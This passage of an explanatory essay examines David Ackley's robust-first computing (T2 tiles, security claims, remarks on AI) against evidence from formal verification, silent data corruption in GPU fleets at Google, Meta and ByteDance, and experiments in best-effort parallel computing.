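The ranking suits a switch, whose users can resend a lost packet. It suits a payroll program less well, because a program that keeps running but pays people the wrong amounts may do more harm than one that stops. Ackley's usual examples are phones, cars and medical equipment, where stopping can be dangerous.

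### From simulation to tiles

Both demonstrations were simulations run on conventional computers, so the only faults that mattered were the ones the experimenters introduced. *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015), the paper that introduced ulam, describes its data from sample programs as anecdotal.

Ackley had prototype tiles as early as 2009, and after retiring from teaching in 2018 he began building a new version, the T2 Tile. That November, the project announced weekly video reports on its Robust-first Computing Wiki. According to Hurst's *Why we might transform computers into "tiles"* (2021), Ackley had several working prototypes by September 2021. They were flat boxes with connectors on all four sides, and a photograph shows seven running together. Hurst reports that tiles can join or leave the group while the others keep working.

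Having tiles join and leave without a restart does test the design, but seven tiles provide almost no evidence about how it scales. At the hypothetical error rate used earlier, seven tiles would make about one undetected error every 16,000 years.

The tiles are also slow for their price. In *A pretty radical take on the future of programming*, an online discussion that Ackley joined, one participant estimated that a T2 tile has 60 by 40 sites, that each site updates about 20 times a second, and that the parts cost about five cents per site. That comes to about $120 for about 48,000 events a second. An event can involve a fair amount of ordinary code, but a conventional processor at that price executes billions of instructions a second.

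In 2018 Ackley introduced digital membranes to address the problem of programs that spread without limit. A membrane is meant to let a program grow, move, divide and merge while keeping its contents separate from its surroundings. Ackley later produced a digital cell that copies itself, and in 2023 he presented *A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine* at the Conference on Artificial Life. *Trust, but Verify* (2026), a study of best-effort supercomputing for digital evolution, cites that paper.

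### Does unpredictability make a machine safer?

Ackley also argues against determinism on security grounds. A deterministic machine gives attackers "utter predictability", he writes, since an attack that works on one copy of a program should work on every identical copy. He doesn't expect best-effort computing to stop all attacks. He compares its benefit to that of sanitation and hygiene, which make a whole population healthier without curing any particular patient.

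The best evidence comes from Ackley's earlier work. In 1997 he, Stephanie Forrest and Anil Somayaji published one of the first proposals to vary programs at random so that an attack on one copy would fail on another. In 2003 he and other colleagues described giving each running program its own scrambled instruction set, which turns an intruder's code into meaningless instructions. Many systems now use a related defense, loading a program's parts at different memory addresses each time it runs, which makes attacks harder. Ackley notes that such ideas were hard to get accepted at first because they all reduce efficiency somewhat.

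This work supports the claim that predictability helps attackers, but it also weakens the case for abandoning determinism, because all these defenses run on deterministic hardware. Software adds the randomness, and the defender controls it.

Mannon tries to answer this. An attacker can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long a program takes to run. If the defender adds random noise, the attacker can repeat the measurement and average the noise away. In a best-effort machine, the components would move around and the attack itself would disturb them, so the attacker could never repeat exactly the same measurement. Programs would also have access only to nearby memory, which would limit what an intruder could reach. These mechanisms are reasonable, but the successes Mannon reports for them are fictional.

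In the online discussion, one skeptic pointed out that consistent machines allow clear security boundaries, and asked whether hostile atoms could move in from a neighboring tile. Another participant recalled a video in which a Fork Bomb loses to a defender that copies itself faster, and wondered how anyone could guarantee that the defender would always be faster.

Ackley replied that he cannot offer the usual logical proofs of security, because they assume deterministic execution and fail when it does. He relies instead on statistical reasoning and on restricting what can run. The functions that control the atoms serve as the machine's "laws of physics", which should rarely change. T2 tiles connect only if their laws match, so a Fork Bomb cannot arrive from another tile unless the local laws already allow one.

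That defense is sensible but traditional, since it depends on keeping unapproved code out. When the laws do change, the T2 protects the update with conventional cryptography. This needs exact calculation, so the tile's security then depends on the kind of reliable computing that Ackley wants to abandon. In the tests by Danglot and colleagues, the MD5 hash function was among the programs that small errors damaged most.

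### What Ackley has said about AI

The 2016 paper appeared at an AI conference, and near the end Ackley considers how his proposal affects AI. He refers to an old division in the field between "neats", who try to build intelligence from exact logic, and "scruffies", who combine whatever methods seem to work. He argues that deterministic hardware has given the neats a "home court advantage" that few people notice, and that it is time they tried "playing an away game" on hardware that isn't deterministic.

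Ackley doesn't explain the advantage in detail, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A long logical deduction is worthless if one step is wrong, so it needs a machine that makes no errors. On such a machine, the ability to cope with errors gives a method no advantage.

The history of AI fits this argument poorly. Neural networks, which learn from examples and tolerate a good deal of noise, came to dominate the field on conventional hardware, even though their robustness may have gone unrewarded there because the hardware was deterministic. Ackley contributed to their revival by co-authoring a 1985 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski on the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random. Much of his part in it was programming the simulator.

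The answer is about research methods and doesn't discuss whether AI is dangerous. Ackley comes closer to that question in his summary of the paper for the Computing Community Consortium, where he calls the lack of robustness in computers "an increasingly risky proposition" as people give machines more responsibility. He is referring to computers in general, however.

Ackley's 2018 story mentions fears that a "super genius AI" would wipe out humanity, and adds that by 2025 people would have been lucky to get that far. People hack partly automated cars and use them to kill hundreds at a football game, and a year later malware in electricity meters helps start a world war. The danger in the story comes from human malice and fragile machines, which is consistent with the rest of his work, but a line in a story is weak evidence of what he thinks about advanced AI.

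Ackley also hosts the podcast *Computing Up* with the computer scientist Michael Littman. They have discussed alignment and existential risk with Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, and AI risks and fairness with the researcher Jonathan Frankle. The episode descriptions list these subjects but do not include Ackley's views on them.

Other people have applied Ackley's ideas to AI. *Robust-First*, a set of instructions for AI agents from skills.sh, credits him with the principle that systems should put survival before correctness, and condenses it to "Survive first. Be correct later." Under one of its rules, a program that is missing a piece of data should log a warning, fill in a reasonable default and carry on. This rule leaves out the redundancy that Ackley's argument depends on. If a company's computer lost the day's exchange rate and filled in 1.00, the billing,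 stock and payroll programs would all keep running and produce wrong results.

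## The case for reliable machines and the evidence from large computers

The everyday argument for deterministic hardware is that it helps programmers find faults. If a payroll program stops when the day's exchange rate is missing, a programmer can run it again, watch it stop at the same place and find out why. Any difference between two runs of the same program on the same inputs has a cause, and a programmer can look for the first step where the runs differ.

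### Repeatable runs and error correction

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, describe a case in which the Chinese technology company ByteDance was training an AI model on about a thousand graphics processors (GPUs). A warning sign appeared after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days changing settings and rerunning the job without progress. The cause was a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of several operations finishes first. It had altered a few rows of a table on one GPU. The model's training loss (a measure of its error) matched that of a correct run at step 3,080 and differed from it by 0.00001 at step 3,081.

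OpGuard records a short fingerprint of the numbers at matching points in two runs and reports the first pair that differs. It has helped diagnose 20 bugs at ByteDance in minutes instead of days. If the hardware gave slightly different answers on every run, a difference of 0.00001 would not be evidence of a bug.

Even with deterministic hardware, engineers who want identical results from every run have to make the additions happen in a set order. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and GPUs working together don't always finish in the same order.

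Error correction also makes long calculations possible. In *70 • Beyond Efficiency*, an online discussion of a podcast episode about Ackley's essay, one participant quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who explains this with Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Each cogwheel stood for one of ten digits and clicked into the nearest of ten positions after every step. The positions are 36 degrees apart, so the click removes any slip of less than 18 degrees. If a wheel slips by half a degree in a random direction at each step, the click always keeps the digit correct. Without it, the slips typically add up to about 50 degrees after 10,000 steps, which is enough to change the digit.

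Ackley accepts that computers have to keep correcting errors, and his own tiles are digital. He objects to software that assumes the correction never fails, and Deutsch's argument doesn't support that assumption.

### What a proof covers

On a deterministic machine, a programmer can also prove in advance what a program will do, as Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024) did for a sorting program in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*. They describe the core task of computer scientists as "writing correct and efficient computer programs", which is almost exactly the attitude Ackley criticizes.

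Their sorter works like quicksort but divides the list into up to 256 buckets at a time instead of two. The team proved that for every list of up to about two billion numbers, the program finishes, puts the numbers in order without losing or adding any, and changes nothing else in memory. The program has about 900 lines, and its specification has eight. To prove that the program meets the specification, the team wrote about 2,500 lines of annotations and spent four person-months on a proof with a million steps, about 4,000 of them done by hand. On large lists of random numbers, the verified program was 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as Java's standard sorter, so the team did not have to sacrifice speed to prove it correct.

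The work also exposed a bug that could make the original version run forever on a list containing the same value many times. Redundancy of the kind Ackley recommends, such as running the program three times and taking a vote, would not have helped because every run would have hung.

The team assumes explicitly that the computer won't run out of memory, and implicitly that its processor works. The program finds the right bucket for a number with up to eight comparisons, each of which halves the number of possible buckets. Suppose the processor gets the first comparison wrong for the lowest number in a list of a million. Even if the later comparisons are all correct, they can only send the number to the lowest bucket in the upper half. It ends up near position 500,000, so the list is out of order even though the theorem is still true.

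Proofs are especially valuable against an opponent searching for the one case that fails. In online comments in August 2024, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that they are the only practical way to secure infrastructure against attacks by AI systems. He was not replying to Ackley. He wants engineers to describe software, cryptography and hardware mathematically and prove that no attacker in a defined class can break certain safety rules. People seldom do this because it takes so much labor, but Omohundro expected AI to greatly reduce that labor. He cited forecasts that AI systems would prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026, and they have since passed that level.

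One of Omohundro's examples is Rowhammer, an attack on the physical memory beneath a program's logic. The attacking program accesses certain memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in nearby cells. Attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro proposes modeling the physics of the memory and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns.

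Ackley distrusts security proofs because they depend on determinism. Omohundro, answering a similar doubt from another commenter, wrote that a proof can set limits on the hardware's behavior, or on the probability of failure where chance is involved, without predicting exactly what the hardware will do. That is a good answer as long as someone can describe how the hardware goes wrong. According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), nobody can yet do this accurately for manufacturing defects.

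### What podcast listeners objected to

The 2024 Future of Coding episode about the essay was sympathetic, and its notes call Ackley's argument "compelling". One host gave several examples of the trade-off between efficiency and robustness, including disk arrays that survive the loss of a drive. All of them came from systems that spread work or data over several machines or disks, which fits Ackley's complaint that techniques for robustness are rarely used in ordinary software.

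In the online discussion, one listener, who had not read the essay, thought the episode confused robustness with simplicity. Simple code tends to have fewer bugs, but the robust version of a program may need more code and so have more bugs. The sorting programs show that robust code can be shorter or longer. Bubble sort is shorter than quicksort, but Beechly's Robustsort needs several sorting methods and a referee.

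Another listener valued robustness mainly as protection against programmers' mistakes. For example, a program that needs a sorted list can sort it every time instead of relying on the rest of the code to keep it in order. This wastes time if the other code is correct, but it limits the damage from any bugs there. Verifying only the sorter would not protect against those bugs.

A third listener objected that robustness is only "a means to an end, just like efficiency", and preferred movements that start from a picture of a better world. Someone else asked whether Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was "robust-first". The question is fair because a harmful program is worse if it is hard to stop. Ackley does say what robustness is for, so the objection applies mostly to putting robustness first as a rule for all software.

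### Chips that give wrong answers

Google and Meta both ran into silent data corruption around 2016, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. In one case Meta (2025) describes, a single miscalculation made rows disappear from the output of a data-processing program. Google engineers described the problem in a 2021 paper, "Cores that don't count".

Mitra and colleagues, who did their research at Google, observe that software engineers usually assume chips always work, and that designers of large systems often assume any hardware error will cause a crash or a hang. They write that "none of these assumptions hold today". Together, the assumptions come close to what Ackley means by hardware determinism.

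They estimate that about one chip in 1,000 silently corrupts data, and Meta gives a similar figure. Known bad processors at Google typically produced one wrong output in about 1,200 hours of checking, and bad AI chips produced one in about 1,100 hours. Multiplying the share of bad chips by the processors' error rate gives roughly one silent error per 1.2 million chip-hours across a fleet whose bad chips haven't been removed. The invented rate used to illustrate Ackley's scaling argument, one error per billion hours, was therefore several hundred times too low.

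In that illustration, every unit was equally likely to fail, but these errors come from a small number of bad chips. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored AI training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the period and only five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. So the owners of a large machine can lower its error rate by removing bad parts, but they have to keep doing so. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, found that 40% of ByteDance's confirmed cases appeared only about a year after the GPU entered service.

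Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so figures based on crashes are probably too low. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites one such figure from Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model to silent corruption. In *Gemini* (2023), a report on its AI models, Google expected such corruption to affect training every week or two.

Faulty chips also fail inconsistently. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. The GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied gave wrong results on anywhere from one in 100 million repeats to all of them. Ackley was right that real faults aren't independent, but many of these chips would give the right answer if the computation were repeated, whereas the mistaken person in his example would give the same wrong directions again.

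This makes these faults hard to catch with tests. Meta (2022) reported that one kind of scheduled test reached each machine about once every 180 days. By 2025 the same tool covered all of Meta's machines every 45 to 60 days, and a quicker one covered them within days. But more frequent testing helps only if the tests trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of bad GPUs.

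### How operators respond

ByteDance solves this by making training exactly repeatable. When something looks wrong, Zheng and colleagues' tool sets up two copies of the job and gives both the same data. If the hardware is healthy, the two copies must agree to the last bit. The tool finds the group of GPUs where the copies first disagree, then replays that group's work beside a healthy group to identify the faulty GPU. Exact repeatability changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

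Lei and colleagues' system checks for errors during training. One check uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing time. Suppose a GPU multiplies the row (2, 3) by a table with the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The result is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. Adding up each row of the table first gives 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If a fault turned the 14 into a 15, the two totals would differ. For large tables, this check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

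Another check compares two calculations of the same intermediate results, which training programs often discard to save memory and calculate again later. This kind of check caught 12 of the 18 incidents. Ackley argues that efficiency eliminates redundancy, but here an effort to save memory created it.

When a check finds something suspicious, the system confirms the error while the GPU would otherwise be idle. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%, and other methods found only one faulty GPU that it had missed. The system also caught a bug in the training software, which partly answers the listener's worry that robust programs would have more bugs.

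All of this is close to what Ackley asked for in 2013. The software shares responsibility for reliability, and idle hardware checks its own computations. But the checks depend on healthy hardware giving exactly the same answer every time, so the engineers have responded to unreliable chips by requiring stricter determinism.

Mitra and colleagues call it "untenable" to expect programmers to make their code resilient to defective chips. They also think traditional fault tolerance takes too much area and energy for wide use, since duplicating a circuit and comparing the results more than doubles both. They want better tests and occasional checks instead, which can work because a defective chip will eventually fail again.

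Failures that raise an alarm are easier to handle. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), when some of Google's chips fail, training resumes on the others within tens of seconds and runs at about 97% of full speed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training. These systems tolerate the loss of hardware well, as Ackley would like, but they still require correct results from the hardware that remains.

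### Computing without waiting

Guaranteeing results also slows computers down, because processors that work together usually wait for one another after every step. If each of 64 processors has a 1% chance of a delay in any step, 47% of steps will be late. With 256 processors, 92% will be late. Moreno and Ofria (2022), in *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware*, argue that such delays, together with the work of recovering from failures, may make perfect reliability impractical on the largest machines.

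In *Trust, but Verify*, Moreno and a larger team tested what happens when processors use whatever messages have arrived instead of waiting for one another. One of their programs simulates the evolution of cells that can form multicellular groups. Spread over 64 machines, with the same amount of work on each, it kept 92% of its single-machine speed, compared with 47% when the machines waited for one another.

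The other program searches for a way to give each point in a network one of three colors so that no neighbors match. It may randomly recolor a point that matches a neighbor. When 64 machines ran this program without waiting for one another, they ran it 12.5 times as fast and ended with 73% less error than when they waited. Moreno and Ofria's earlier account of similar experiments reports a largest speedup of 7.8 times, so the size of the gain probably depends on the setup.

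The team also ran the coloring program as 256 processes, with and without a machine that was performing poorly. Including that machine greatly increased the worst message delays and losses, in some cases by orders of magnitude, but hardly changed median performance.

These results complicate the claim that efficiency and robustness conflict. In Ackley's card-sorting test, the robust program did more work than the others. Here, the program that tolerated a bad machine was also faster, because the team had removed waiting, which takes time without repairing anything. Ackley's 2016 proposal fits this result better than his 2013 essay, because by 2016 he was arguing that giving up guarantees would allow larger machines.

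The team's other experiments ran on a Cerebras chip, a single piece of silicon with about 880,000 small processors. The experiments simulated the evolution of millions of organisms, too many to record every birth, so each organism carried a short inherited marker and the team reconstructed family trees from samples. In February 2026, data copied from part of one row of processors began to arrive with errors in about 5% of the 32-bit words. This spoiled 0.03% of the samples. The team excluded the bad data and kept working for the two months that the chip remained in service.

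This was a mild test of best-effort computing. The errors affected only the copies that left the chip, and runtime checks confirmed that the simulation itself was sound. The experiments on separate machines were also mild. A process could discard a message if its outgoing queue was full, but the communication software guaranteed delivery of every message that was sent. The programs therefore had to cope with late and missing messages, but not incorrect ones.

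Giving up synchronization also caused problems. The team could no longer repeat a run exactly. On the Cerebras chip, organisms migrated slightly more often in one direction, so family lines drifted from the bottom of the chip to the top. Nothing crashed, and the researchers noticed only because the family trees looked odd. An error like this could easily end up in a published result. The researchers accept that some fields should keep reliable machines, for example where regulations require it. They consider evolution unusually tolerant of errors because organisms refill empty space and selection removes defective ones.

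They also name stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods used to train most neural networks, as a good candidate for best-effort computing, since it already works with noisy estimates. ByteDance's experience suggests a drawback, which is that training can tolerate errors well enough to hide them. When Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Meta warns that corrupted values can build up over weeks or months while training appears to make progress, and that engineers may then struggle to find the faulty chip.
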